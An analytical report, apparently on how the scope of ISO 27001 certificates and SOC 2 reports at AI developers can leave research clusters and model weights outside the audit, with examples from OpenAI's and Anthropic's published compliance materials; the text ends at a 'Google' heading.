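Whether the product team's ISMS must address this depends on what management counts as information within the scope. If the weights themselves are in scope, their secrecy is at risk wherever a copy exists, so the risk assessment should include the copy on the cluster. If the scope covers only the production servers and the data on them, the product team isn't responsible for the other copy. The standard doesn't specify which reading is correct. The first makes more sense for security, because a thief gets the same model from either copy, but the second costs the company less.

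Even on the first reading, management wouldn't have to bring the cluster into scope. It could ask the research team to delete its copy or restrict access to it. It could also accept the risk, since ISO 27001 allows the person responsible for a risk to accept whatever risk remains after treatment.

The certificate is even less likely to cover models that never reach the product team. If researchers use an unreleased model through an internal endpoint on the cluster, there is no handover for the product team to manage. The auditor might happen to see some of the relevant controls, for example if researchers and product engineers use the same login system. But an auditor reviewing that system for the API wouldn't necessarily check the list of people who can call the unreleased model.

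The developer could instead put training inside the scope. Microsoft did so for at least one platform in Microsoft 365. Read describes an environment there that teams use to process data and train machine-learning models, and that customers never use directly. BSI's auditors looked at how staff get access to it, including background checks and employee training, and how engineers review changes to its code. By contrast, their notes on the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot mention the interface to its large language model but not where or how that model was trained.

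## How Annex A controls are included or excluded in the statement of applicability

Once management has set the scope of its ISMS, it decides which controls to apply within that scope. The statement of applicability records whether each of the 93 controls in Annex A is included or excluded. The included controls apply only to what is in scope, though a customer might read a long list of them as evidence about the whole company.

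### From a risk to a treatment plan

Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 sets out how a company gets from its risk assessment to its statement of applicability. Suppose an AI developer's certificate covers only the API that customers use, which management takes to mean the production servers and the data on them. One risk is that an engineer could copy customers' prompts. The developer has to judge how likely that is and how much harm it would do, rank it against other risks, and name a risk owner, the person accountable for dealing with it, who in this case is the head of API engineering.

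The developer then takes six steps:

1. It chooses how to treat the risk. In its draft rules for certification bodies, ISO/IEC lists options such as giving up the activity that creates the risk, removing the source and changing the likelihood. The developer can't run an API without engineers, so it decides to make theft less likely.
2. It determines which controls it needs. It decides to have fewer administrators and to keep records of what they do.
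3. It compares its list with Annex A. It notices that it has no process for removing access when people change teams, and adds one.
4. It writes the statement of applicability.
5. It draws up a treatment plan. For example, the infrastructure team will start regular access reviews by March.
6. The head of API engineering approves the plan and accepts the risk that remains, such as two administrators stealing prompts together.

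Annex A comes in only at the third step. *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)*, a practitioner's blog post about the 2013 edition, argues that a company has to choose controls based on its own risks and can't adopt a generic set just because someone recommended it, even if the controls appear in Annex A.

Clause 6.1.3 of ISO 27001 requires risk owners to approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk, but it doesn't require them to approve the statement of applicability. If an AI developer leaves its research cluster out of scope, its risk assessment can omit the risk that a researcher copies an unreleased model from the cluster. The head of research may have a plan for that risk, but the standard doesn't require anyone to sign a document accepting it.

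### What the statement must contain

ISO/IEC requires four things in the statement:

- the controls that the company has found necessary
- its justification for including them
- whether it has implemented them
- its justification for excluding any Annex A control

The clause refers to "necessary" controls, but companies usually label them "applicable". *The importance of your Statement of Applicability when implementing ISO 27001*, a guide from Australia's employment department (DEWR), uses "applicable" for controls that a company decides it should implement. It uses "not applicable" for controls that aren't relevant to the business and that the company won't implement. The company has to give reasons for both decisions.

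"Applicable" therefore means that the company needs a control, not that it has one. A developer could mark monitoring as applicable and state in the next column that it isn't implemented yet. Clause 8.3 requires the company to carry out its treatment plan, so it can't ignore the gap, but the standard sets no deadline. An auditor might accept an unfinished control if the plan for it is credible. Readers of a statement therefore need the implementation column to tell whether an applicable control is in place.

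The reasons for including a control can be very brief. The blog post quotes a draft of ISO/IEC 27005, the guidance on managing information security risk, under which a company could justify every control by saying that its risk assessment showed the control was necessary. A single sentence, "All the controls have been implemented", could also cover implementation. The draft would allow only controls that come from the risk assessment, while DEWR also accepts controls that a company adds for legal, contractual or marketing reasons.

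DEWR also recommends that the company describe how it implements each control, or link the control to the relevant policy or procedure. If a control applies to several sites or systems, the company can record its status at each one. A reader could then see, for example, that the company keeps good logs on its main servers but poor ones on its backups, which a single tick for "logging" wouldn't show.

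An exclusion doesn't always mean that protection is missing. *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* quotes guidance for auditors that says a company can exclude an Annex A control because it uses its own variation instead. Annex A has no control specifically for model weights, so a developer might add its own, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights.

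### Excluding a system and excluding a control

Management can use the scope to leave systems out of an ISO 27001 audit, and the statement of applicability to leave out controls. The table shows the difference for a developer that marks logging as applicable and excludes the control on outsourced development.

| System | Logging, marked applicable | Outsourced development, excluded |
|---|---|---|
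| API servers (in scope) | The developer needs logs here, and the auditor can test them | The developer must give a reason, which the auditor can dispute |
| Research cluster (out of scope) | The cluster may or may not keep logs | Outside contractors may write the training code, with or without supervision |

Neither entry in the bottom row depends on what the developer wrote in its statement of applicability. With the cluster out of scope, the developer could mark all 93 controls as applicable, implement them all on the API servers and keep no logs on the cluster, and its statement would still be accurate. A customer worried about the theft of an unreleased model would learn more from a statement that excluded five controls but had the cluster in scope.

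The developer has to justify in writing the exclusion of even one Annex A control. But clause 4.3 doesn't require a written reason for leaving the research cluster out of scope, even though none of the 93 controls then has to apply there.

A narrow scope can also make a control irrelevant. If nobody in the certified part of a company uses outside programmers, the company can exclude the control on outsourced development, even if another department uses hundreds of them. The stated reason for the exclusion would be correct for the scope, but it would mislead anyone who thought it described the whole company.

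### How few controls companies exclude

Most companies treat the statement of applicability as an internal document, but some publish theirs. The cybersecurity company Sophos approved its statement in August 2025. Sophos' *Statement of Applicability* marks 92 controls as applicable and excludes only control 8.30, on outsourced development, because Sophos doesn't outsource development.

*Statement Of Applicability* (Thomas, 2024), from the workplace assessment company Thomas International, excludes no Annex A controls. The *Statement of Applicability* for the Dutch software company Visma Verzuim (Koman, 2023) also excludes none. Ropo's *Statement of Applicability and status of information security controls* (2026), from a Finnish invoicing company, excludes two.

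| Statement | Applicable | Excluded, with the reason | Implementation status | Scope text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 93 | None | Not given | No |
| Koman, for Visma Verzuim | 93 | None | All implemented | Yes |
| Sophos | 92 | 8.30, outsourced development: the company does none | All 92 implemented | No |
| Ropo | 91 | 7.11, supporting utilities, and 8.30: neither applies to the ISMS scope | All 91 implemented | No |

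Across the four statements, the companies made 372 decisions and excluded a control three times. This is a small sample, companies with awkward exclusions may be less willing to publish their statements, and none of the four trains frontier models. Still, the low number of exclusions makes sense because the controls are worded so broadly. Any company with employees, computers and suppliers needs some rules on access, backups and contracts. Outsourced development is one of the few activities that a company might not do at all.

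Even that exclusion depends partly on how a company fills in the statement. Thomas marks outsourced development as applicable because the control keeps its security requirements in force when suppliers develop software, but it doesn't say whether any supplier does. Another company in Sophos's position could reasonably have done the same and listed all 93 controls as applicable.

The number of applicable controls is a poor measure of how much an auditor examined. A company that certifies one small product can include all 93 Annex A controls as easily as one that certifies everything it runs, and perhaps more easily, because it has fewer systems to implement them on.

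The missing scope text is a bigger problem for readers. The four required items don't include the scope, and only Koman prints it. Visma Verzuim's scope covers customer information in the development, hosting, maintenance, sales and support of its online software, and the company's own corporate information, so a reader can tell that the ticks apply to development work. Ropo gives the scope as its reason for both exclusions but doesn't print it, so a reader of that document alone can't check whether the reason is good. Excluding control 7.11, which deals with power failures and similar disruptions, might make sense if an outside provider ran the data centers, but Ropo doesn't explain.

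The reasons for including controls are also thin. Sophos gives the same phrase about business requirements for 86 of its 92 applicable controls and cites legal or regulatory requirements for the other six. Its key includes "results of risk assessment" as a possible reason, but Sophos doesn't use it for any control. Koman cites the risk assessment for nearly every control without naming a risk. Ropo attributes its controls on logging, monitoring and separate environments to "adopted best practice". Thomas writes a short paragraph for each control, but much of the text could apply to any company. For instance, its reason for managing privileged access is that attackers target privileged accounts.

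A reader can't trace any control in the four statements to a particular risk, or find out how strictly the company applies it. These companies may well have detailed risk assessments that they sensibly keep private, and the auditor can ask for the documents behind the statement. Watkins (2024), who co-edited the standard for certification bodies, writes in *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* that the standard requires auditors to consider the boundary of the ISMS, the risk assessment, and how risk decisions relate to the treatment plan and the statement.

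### Six controls on an API and a research cluster

The developer whose scope is its customer API might mark all 93 controls as applicable and implemented. Six of them bear directly on what staff can do with models and data. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, has guidance on each one, which gives a fair idea of what an auditor might look at. The guidance isn't binding, so the developer could meet a control in another way. Watkins notes that the certification standard also has a table of possible evidence for each Annex A control. The table indicates where auditors might test a system or inspect something in person.

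Segregation of duties (5.3) means splitting a sensitive task so that no one can carry out all of it alone. The examples in the guidance include writing and reviewing code, and requesting and approving access. An auditor might pick a recent change to the API and check that the engineer who wrote it didn't also approve it. On the research cluster, which is out of scope, one researcher may be able to change a training script, run it and export the finished weights without involving anyone else. Under the guidance, small organizations that find segregation difficult can use closer supervision or monitoring instead. A small research team would have to show the auditor a substitute of this kind if the cluster were in scope.

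For access rights (5.18), the auditor could take a list of employees who recently left or changed jobs and check whether their API accounts are still open. The auditor could also ask for the central record of who has access, and for evidence that the owner of the information approved that access. ISO/IEC warns about cloning, where an administrator sets up a new account by copying an existing user's permissions, which can give people more access than they need. New researchers might get their cluster accounts this way, with permission to read the weights of every model in training, and neither the statement nor the audit would reveal it.

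For privileged access rights (8.2), the guidance recommends individual administrator accounts instead of a shared one such as "root", and temporary rights for a specific job where possible. For the API, an auditor might ask for the list of administrators on the production servers, choose a few names and ask who approved each one and why. The auditor wouldn't learn how many administrators the cluster has, and there may be many more of them, since researchers may want such rights to install software or restart a failed training run. Anyone with these rights can probably read whatever the machine stores, including unannounced models.

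Logging (8.15) creates a record of who did what and when. An auditor could ask an engineer to open a test record in the API's database, then check that the log shows the event with the right name and time. The auditor could also check that administrators can't delete logs of their own activity, as the guidance recommends. On the cluster, the auditor could check whether copying a checkpoint, a version of the weights saved during training, is logged. If staff use an unreleased model through an internal endpoint, the auditor could also check whether the company can later reconstruct what they asked it to do, since a developer could log its customers' requests thoroughly without logging its researchers' requests.

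Monitoring (8.16) matters because logs are of limited use if nobody looks at them. ISO/IEC advises companies to establish a baseline of normal behavior, including when, where and how often each user connects, and to set up alerts for anything unusual. An auditor might choose an alert from the past few months and check how the staff handled it. A baseline for the API wouldn't work well for the cluster, where researchers may routinely move terabytes of data at odd hours, so theft of a model could look much like ordinary work. Telling the two apart would take some effort, and the auditor has no occasion to ask whether the developer has made it.

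Control 8.31, on the separation of development, test and production environments, is different because it explicitly concerns systems that customers don't use. An auditor could check that the API's test servers are separate from its production servers and that no one can change both without review. The guidance recommends controlling access to development and test environments, monitoring them, and not copying sensitive information into them unless they have equivalent controls.

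The auditor might therefore ask whether the research cluster is a development environment for the API. There is a good case that it is, since the cluster produces the API's main component. The developer could answer that its engineers write the API's software on other machines, and that training models is a separate activity outside the scope. The guidance doesn't settle this. It mentions "training environments", but these are systems for teaching users.

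Even if the auditor accepts the developer's answer, they can still examine the connection between the cluster and the API from the API's side. They can check whether a researcher could log in to a production server from the cluster, or install a new model on that server without approval. Those checks help protect customers from a careless or malicious researcher, but they do little to protect the weights on the cluster.

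## What auditors and certification bodies can do about a narrow scope

An auditor can't force an AI developer to include its research cluster in a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For example, a developer can request an audit of its customer API and leave out the cluster where it trains its models. The auditor can turn down the work, criticize a description that misleads readers, or withhold a certificate. But these powers concern the service or management system the developer has chosen, so they apply to the cluster only where it affects that service or system.

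### Before a SOC 2 auditor accepts the work

The main rules for a SOC 2 auditor come from two attestation standards, AT-C 105, which applies to every attestation engagement, and AT-C 205, which applies to examinations, including SOC 2. CPA Exam Coach's *Attestation Engagement Reports A20-238x*, written for exam candidates, lists what the auditor must check before accepting an engagement. Among other things, the company must take responsibility for the subject matter, the subject matter must be appropriate, and the criteria must be suitable and available. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide also has auditors assess the company's principal service commitments, according to the 2018 edition's contents list on the site of the bookseller World of Books.

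Under AT-C 105, a subject is appropriate if the auditor can identify it, evaluate it consistently against the criteria and gather evidence about it. A customer API easily meets these conditions. An edition of the guide from before 2018 required more. Unified Compliance's *Determine the accurateness of the audit assertion's in scope system description*, a compilation of extracts from audit rules, includes an instruction for auditors to consider the scope of the system and its functions before they accept or continue an engagement. An auditor could cite this instruction when asking why the cluster is missing, but it sets no minimum scope.

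The requirement that criteria be suitable is even less help against a narrow scope. According to the training company CPAacademy, criteria should be objective, relevant and measurable. The trust services criteria meet that test whether the developer applies them to one API or to everything it owns.

The auditor can do more with the check on service commitments. If the API contract promises to protect customers' prompts wherever the developer stores them, but the draft description mentions only prompts on production servers, the auditor can ask the developer to include the full promise, which may extend to the cluster. A promise to the general public to protect model weights from foreign spies is harder to use. According to KSM, the 2022 guide advises companies to list only commitments that relate to their overall objective, and a developer could argue that its objective here is to provide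 the API.

Once work has begun, the auditor has a firmer rule in AT-C 105, which forbids agreeing to change the terms of an engagement without reasonable justification. The *Subject Index* to the 2018 guide lists the system boundary as a topic in the guide's passage on such changes. If the developer asked to remove the cluster from scope after the auditor found shared administrator passwords there, the auditor should refuse. The developer can still leave the cluster out from the start or drop it from next year's engagement.

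An auditor who still objects to the scope can decline the work. Outsiders would probably never hear about the refusal, and the developer could offer the same scope to another firm.

### When the system description misleads

After accepting an engagement, the auditor judges the system that the developer picked. *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a chapter in a practitioner's handbook, gives the main objectives as obtaining reasonable assurance that the subject matter is free from material misstatement and expressing an opinion on it. These objectives don't include deciding whether the developer should have picked different subject matter.

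AT-C 205 requires the auditor to consider whether the description is misleading "within the context of the engagement". The 2018 guide, in Unified Compliance's extracts, covers both deliberate and accidental omissions of material information that might affect readers' decisions. Its example is a company that fails to describe significant processing at another location that is already within the scope. This example would support an auditor's objection if the developer processed API requests on its research cluster without mentioning it, but not if the cluster only trained future models.

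An auditor who finds an omission normally asks the company to correct it. If the company refuses, the report can be materially misstated, according to Linford & Co. Schellman warns clients that a material omission that could mislead readers will lead to a qualified opinion. Linford & Co's *Risk of Material Misstatement* lists qualified and adverse opinions as possible results, depending on how widespread the problem is.

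| Opinion on the description | When the auditor gives it | Possible case at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The description has no material misstatement | It covers the API and makes no claim about the cluster, which the API doesn't use |
| Qualified | It has a material fault that affects only part of it | It omits a nightly job that copies some customers' prompts to the cluster |
| Adverse | Its faults are material and pervasive | It places the whole service on production servers, but most requests run on the cluster |
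| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence, and the possible faults could be material and pervasive | The developer won't let the auditor find out which machines handle requests |

The last case is a "scope limitation", which in auditing means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence about something inside the agreed scope. A narrow system boundary is not a scope limitation, so a developer that excludes its cluster from the outset can get a clean opinion. It may not get one if it includes the cluster and then refuses the auditor access to the logs.

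The developer also can't avoid a qualified opinion by admitting the omission in its assertion. CPAacademy points out that under AT-C 205, a qualified or adverse opinion should address the subject matter itself, even if the assertion acknowledges the misstatement.

The auditor can't object without knowing what the cluster does. Earlier guidance in Unified Compliance's compilation suggests reading contracts and internal audit reports, watching staff at work and getting a list of customers. An auditor who uses these methods to follow customer data through the API may find the nightly copying job, which one who relies mostly on the developer's own diagram may miss.

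A milder option is for the auditor to add a paragraph pointing out that the examination did not cover model training. The contents list at World of Books includes a section on such paragraphs, which draw attention to a matter without changing the opinion. The auditor would decide whether to add one for a cluster that the API doesn't depend on.

If someone stole the API's model from the cluster after the audit period but before the auditor signed the report, the auditor would have to consider whether readers needed to know. The guide calls for adequate disclosure when an event is so significant that leaving it out would mislead readers. The report might therefore mention the theft, but the cluster's access controls would still be outside the examination.

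### Is it misleading to leave out the cluster?

The argument for leaving the cluster out is that the report is about the API, and customers want to know whether the developer protects the data they send and keeps the service running. Schellman treats a customer-site installation of a product as inside the boundary only if it is necessary to deliver the service or meet the service commitments. Applying the same rule to the cluster suggests that it isn't necessary to deliver the service if the developer could switch it off and the API would still work normally the next day. Customers would eventually miss out on new models, but the report covers the present service.

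That argument fails if the cluster holds customer data that the developer has promised to protect. The cluster then matters to a service commitment, even if the API would run without it, so adding a sentence to the description wouldn't be enough. If nobody controls who can read the prompts on the cluster, the developer may be failing to meet its commitment, and the auditor may have to qualify the opinion on the controls as well as the one on the description. The developer could fix this by bringing the relevant part of the cluster into scope or by deleting the data, which would probably be cheaper.

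The case is less clear if the cluster holds only the model weights that the API serves. The SOC 2 criteria refer to the company's commitments, and most customers have no contract that promises to keep the developer's own weights secret. An auditor who objected to the scope only because the cluster holds the weights would have trouble pointing to a broken commitment. A critic could still say that a report on the API's security misleads readers if anyone on the research staff can copy the API's most valuable component from the cluster. A thief could also study the stolen model to find inputs that make it misbehave, then use them against the API's customers.

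If customers adapt a model with their own documents, the adapted weights may reproduce parts of those documents, so a promise to protect the documents arguably covers every copy of those weights. The risk of tampering also gives the auditor a stronger argument than the risk of theft does, but as in an ISO 27001 audit of the API, it mainly supports examining the handover of new weights, not the cluster itself.

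An auditor has good grounds to object to a scope that excludes the cluster if the cluster stores or processes API customers' data. The grounds are weak if it holds only the developer's own models, and weaker still if those models are unreleased and no customer uses them, although their theft could do more harm to outsiders.

### The 2026 draft attestation standards

The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed revisions to AT-C 105 and AT-C 205 in February 2026. The changes would apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029 (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*). The board received 23 responses by its June deadline (AICPA, *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability*, 2026).

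The draft would tighten the rules on evidence and risk assessment. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* explains that when the subject is whether controls operate effectively, auditors would assess risk against the underlying objective. For many other subjects, they would consider risks to characteristics such as completeness, which sounds useful against a narrow scope. In a SOC 2 report, the objective comes from the company's service commitments, so the assessment would still start from the service the developer chose. The article describes no change to who sets the system boundary.

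Withdrawal matters to scope only as an auditor's last resort when a client refuses to correct a misleading description. The draft would let auditors withdraw "when practicable" rather than "when possible under applicable law or regulation". The US Government Accountability Office, which writes auditing standards for government bodies, preferred the old wording because the new one could confuse government auditors, who may be legally restricted from withdrawing (GAO, 2026). A private firm auditing an AI developer would rarely face such restrictions.

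### What a certification body must check

Certification bodies work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of any management system, and ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, which adds rules for information security. The second requires them to confirm that the client has addressed clause 4.3 of ISO 27001, the requirement on setting a scope. They must also check that the risk assessment extends to the boundaries of the certified activities and that the statement of applicability matches those boundaries.

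ISO/IEC 27006-1 is more specific about interfaces. The certification body must make sure that the client addresses its interfaces with any service or activity not completely within the scope of the ISMS, and includes them in its risk assessment. The standard's example is IT systems or databases shared with other organizations, but the wording is broad enough to include a company's own research department. This reduces the doubt that clause 4.3 leaves about internal departments.

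A certification body could therefore object if the developer's risk assessment for the API ignored the cluster, because the API gets its models from there and the two may share a login system. The auditor could record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement of the standard. If it were major, the developer would have to correct it before getting a certificate, and the certification body would have to verify the correction. But the developer could correct the nonconformity without bringing the cluster into scope, by adding the API's interface with the cluster to its risk assessment and testing each model on arrival.

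The certification body also influences the certificate's wording. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the scope on a certificate to be neither misleading nor ambiguous about the activities, products and services at each site. If the ISMS covers only the API, the auditor should object to "development and operation of AI models", because many readers would think it included training. "Operation of the customer API" would be accurate. This is probably the certification body's most useful power for outsiders, because accurate wording lets them see that the scope is narrow even when the body can't widen it.

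A developer might refuse to show auditors how unreleased models move from the cluster to production because it wants to keep that secret. ISO/IEC 27006-1 requires the certification body to ask beforehand what information it won't be able to see, and to decide whether it can audit the ISMS properly without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the developer arranges access. Like a SOC 2 scope limitation, this rule applies only to evidence about the chosen ISMS and doesn't give auditors access to the rest of the company.

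ISO/IEC 17021-1 can even make a scope narrower, because it requires the certification body to remove any part of the scope where the client has seriously or persistently failed to meet the requirements. Suppose a developer had included its research cluster and repeatedly failed to control administrator access there. The certification body might remove the cluster and leave the API certified, if the smaller ISMS still met the standard. A reader who saw only the new certificate wouldn't know why the cluster was missing.

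### Misleading use of a certificate

A company can have an accurate certificate and still advertise it misleadingly. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to bind their clients to rules against making misleading statements about their certification, suggesting that it applies to activities or sites outside the scope, or presenting it as approval of a product.

A developer whose ISO 27001 certificate is scoped to its API would break the rules by saying "our training cluster is ISO 27001 certified". It would also break them by saying "our model is ISO 27001 certified", since the certificate covers a management system rather than a model. "We are ISO 27001 certified" is harder to judge, because it's true in the ordinary sense. On a page about protecting model weights, though, it could suggest that the research cluster is in scope, so the certification body would have to look at the context.

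If a company misrepresents what its certificate covers, the certification body can ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicize the misuse or take legal action. Certification bodies must also disclose a client's certified scope on request and have a process for complaints, so outsiders can check a company's claims and report misleading ones. These duties are easier to enforce against an accredited certification body. Even a successful complaint would only change how the company advertises its certificate, without widening the scope.

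The AICPA's ethics code also prohibits misleading advertising, but it applies only to accountants. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, auditors are also responsible for how vendors promote the auditors' services, such as by promising a "clean audit". The article doesn't cover developers that exaggerate the scope of their own SOC 2 reports.

### Pressure on auditors

In both schemes, the company that chooses the scope also pays the auditor. ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes this as a potential threat to a certification body's impartiality. An auditor who questions a narrow scope risks losing the client to a competitor that doesn't, and has little to gain, because the standards allow a narrow scope in most cases. A wider scope would bring a larger fee, but only if the client agreed to pay it.

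In February 2026, four members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group warned about quick, templated reports. Sean Linton, who chairs the group, told the Journal of Accountancy that mid-sized accounting firms face "intense fee pressures". According to the article, a rushed auditor may accept a client's answers where the matter needs a more thorough check. The article is mainly about the quality of testing and reporting. It mentions scope only briefly, in Linton's comment on the value of a "properly scoped" examination and in its advice that companies ask prospective auditors about scope. If an AI developer wants a narrow report, that advice does little to protect anyone else.

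In April, the AICPA's ethics staff addressed scope, but mainly the risk that software vendors might control it instead of the auditor. Journal of Accountancy gives examples of vendors that set the examination fee as part of a package or impose a fixed deadline. Any arrangement that limits the auditor's ability to set scope and timing can threaten independence. If safeguards can't solve the problem, the auditor should decline or stop the work. The article doesn't describe a client's choice of a small system as a threat to independence in itself.

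A further alert in May went to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, through an item in the AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) whose title concerns the hours that firms spend on SOC 2 engagements. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes concern about identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If a reviewer sees warning signs such as an unreasonably short timeline, the review team may compare about five SOC 2 engagements from different partners. Work that isn't adapted to each client's risks can count as "nonconforming", which makes a deficiency in the firm's peer review report more likely.

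The May alert, as the journal describes it, concerns how audit firms plan and test their work, not which systems their clients include in scope. Better planning could still help a little, because an auditor who studies a developer's particular risks is more likely to notice customer prompts on a research cluster. But a firm could carefully tailor its examination of an API, never look at the cluster, and give a peer reviewer no reason to object.

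## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers say their audits cover

OpenAI gives its full SOC 2 report only to users who log in to its portal, and Anthropic tells customers to request copies of its compliance documents. Everyone else has to infer the scope of these audits from product lists, announcements and a few certificates.

Most of these sources name products. A research cluster isn't a product, so it wouldn't appear in a product list even if an auditor had examined it. If a developer's list omits research systems, that is a reason to ask about them, but it doesn't prove that the audit excluded them. Few developers are as explicit as METR, whose management named developer sandboxes as out of scope in its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025).

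### OpenAI

A SOC 3 report for October to December 2022, available as a copy on the document-sharing site Scribd, describes an early version of OpenAI's system boundary. It covers the OpenAI API and carves out Microsoft Azure. The staff groups it lists are executives, Applied AI, IT, security and human resources, with no research group. That is consistent with a boundary drawn around operating the API, but it doesn't show that researchers had no access to the API's systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during those three months and has added many products since, so the report is now mainly of historical interest.

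OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report is a Type 2 report for July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, and covers every trust services category except processing integrity, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. The previous report covered the first half of 2025. *Codex CLI HIPAA Compliance in 2026* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post on using OpenAI's coding tool under US health privacy law, still listed that earlier report as current in April 2026, when customers had no test results for anything after June 2025. The post also listed a current SOC 3 report on the portal, which would be the best place for an outsider to look for the current boundary of the audited system.

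The confidentiality category could cover model weights. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page begins with a commitment to protect its models and customer data. Only the full report would show whether management treats that sentence as a service commitment.

#### The product matrix

For the products in scope, OpenAI refers readers to its *Product compliance status* page (2026), dated July 28. The page has a table of eight enterprise products, with ticks for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a related privacy standard. Six products have all three ticks: the API Platform, the work and coding assistant Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise, and the versions of ChatGPT for education, healthcare and teachers. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a managed service for building voice and chat agents, have two each. The consumer version of ChatGPT isn't among the eight.

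OpenAI counts a product as in scope if it is "covered by the controls assessed under that framework". A new product might therefore get a tick because it runs on infrastructure whose controls the auditor had already tested, even if the auditor never looked at the product itself. The key at the bottom of the page is even vaguer. It defines a tick as "publicly supported or in scope", without explaining "publicly supported", and a blank as either "not in scope" or "not applicable".

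A product could also have a tick in the matrix without appearing in the SOC 2 report if OpenAI launched and added it after June 2026, when the report's coverage ends.

OpenAI defines data handling and service commitments for Presence separately for each deployment, including what the system logs, how long it keeps data and who can access it. It advises customers to treat the documents for their own deployment as definitive. A bank using Presence for customer support therefore can't tell from the matrix, even if the tick is up to date, whether an auditor considered the promises in the bank's own contract.

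#### The ISO certificates

OpenAI describes its ISO 27001 certificate more narrowly. On both its portal and its security page, it says the certificate covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. But the matrix also has ISO 27001 ticks for Codex and for the healthcare and teachers' versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI may have extended the certificate without updating the text. It may also regard the healthcare and teachers' versions as variants of Enterprise and Edu, though that wouldn't explain Codex.

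The certificate itself should settle the question, and OpenAI says anyone can view it on the portal. The portal also lists an "ISO SoA", presumably the statement of applicability, which may not include the scope.

OpenAI describes its certification more loosely in the portal's introduction, where it writes that its products "are also ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, and 27701 certified". Further down, it correctly describes the certificate as covering an ISMS for the three services. A customer who read only the introduction could easily think that an auditor had certified ChatGPT itself.

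OpenAI's broadest claim is about ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing the risks of AI systems. OpenAI says its management system under this standard covers its consumer and business "products and models", in its role as both a producer and a provider of AI. The word "producer" suggests that the scope includes making models as well as selling access to them. If so, this is the only OpenAI audit whose public description comes close to covering research. But readers would learn little from it about staff access. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page notes that the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls, so OpenAI could hold the certificate however many people could copy an unreleased model.

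#### A self-assessment among the audits

One item on OpenAI's list of accreditations involves no outside audit. The company says the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has "evaluated" its API and business products through a public registry called STAR. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), this is a Level 1 entry, meaning OpenAI filled in a yes/no questionnaire about its own controls. OpenAI's badge for the scheme does include the words "Self-Assessment".

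The questionnaire may still be useful to a customer because it covers particular controls, but it is not independent evidence. The entry's title also limits it to four named products.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's certifications page lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports, and ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates. The page doesn't give the audit periods, the trust services categories or the wording of any scope. Customers have to go to Anthropic's trust portal for those.

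The page is about commercial products "such as" Claude for Work and the Anthropic API. Anthropic sends users of its consumer plans to another page, including those who use the coding tool Claude Code through one of those plans. Which page applies to Claude Code therefore depends on the user's account.

This could reflect the audit's actual scope, or just how Anthropic organizes its help pages. If consumer and business conversations run on the same servers, the auditor may have tested controls that protect both, even though Anthropic advertises the result only to businesses. The page doesn't mention internal use of Claude.

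Texas approved Claude for use by its state agencies in April 2026. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) states that Claude for Enterprise runs inside Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment" and that all processing for the API happens there too. Anthropic probably supplied this text, since the form asks for a description of the service in 200 words or less.

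The phrase names an environment instead of a product, which makes it more informative than most descriptions of scope. If Anthropic drew its system boundary around production, an internal model endpoint would be in scope only if it ran on production systems. But the text was meant to tell state agencies where Claude processes their data, so Anthropic had no reason to mention other environments its auditor might have assessed.

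The Texas Department of Information Resources document also states that Anthropic doesn't train models on customer data from Claude for Enterprise, and doesn't train on API customers' prompts and outputs "by default". The phrase "by default" allows for training on data that API customers agree to share. The training policy affects audit scope because customer data on a research cluster would give a SOC 2 auditor the best reason to examine that cluster.

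OpenAI makes a similar promise to businesses, but lets individual users choose whether it trains on their conversations. The customer data most likely to reach OpenAI's research cluster therefore comes from consumer ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't include in its matrix of SOC 2 products.

#### What Anthropic says about ISO 42001

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. Schellman, which also issued Microsoft's Azure certificate, issued it. The announcement mentions policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, and "developing" could well include training. However, Anthropic doesn't quote the scope statement there and instead directs readers to the certificate in its Trust Center, which should have the exact wording.

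The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), created or renewed in October, gives the company's name and a general description of the standard, but not the wording of the certificate's scope. Its title only identifies who holds the certificate. Although the title of OpenAI's entry names four products, the lack of product names in Anthropic's does not mean that its certificate covers the whole company.

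#### Controls outside the audit pages

Anthropic has said more about internal access in its Transparency Hub, a collection of statements about its voluntary commitments. There, Anthropic (2025) reported that it protects its models with multifactor authentication, checks on each user's access, and two-party controls, which require a second person's involvement. It runs its internal model evaluations on its own infrastructure, while outside evaluators use the API with settings that prevent storage of their content.

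These statements relate much more closely to research clusters and experimental tooling than anything on the certifications page does. But they appear under a heading about security during external testing, so it isn't clear whether the two-party controls apply to every copy of a model, such as a half-trained checkpoint on a cluster.

In the same document, Anthropic says that it has a cybersecurity program designed for AI model development, that independent assessors evaluate its security measures, and that it shares the results in its Trust Center. It doesn't say that the assessors tested the two-party controls, or that the SOC 2 report covers the cybersecurity program. The controls may work as Anthropic describes, but the only evidence here is the company's own statement.

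### Google

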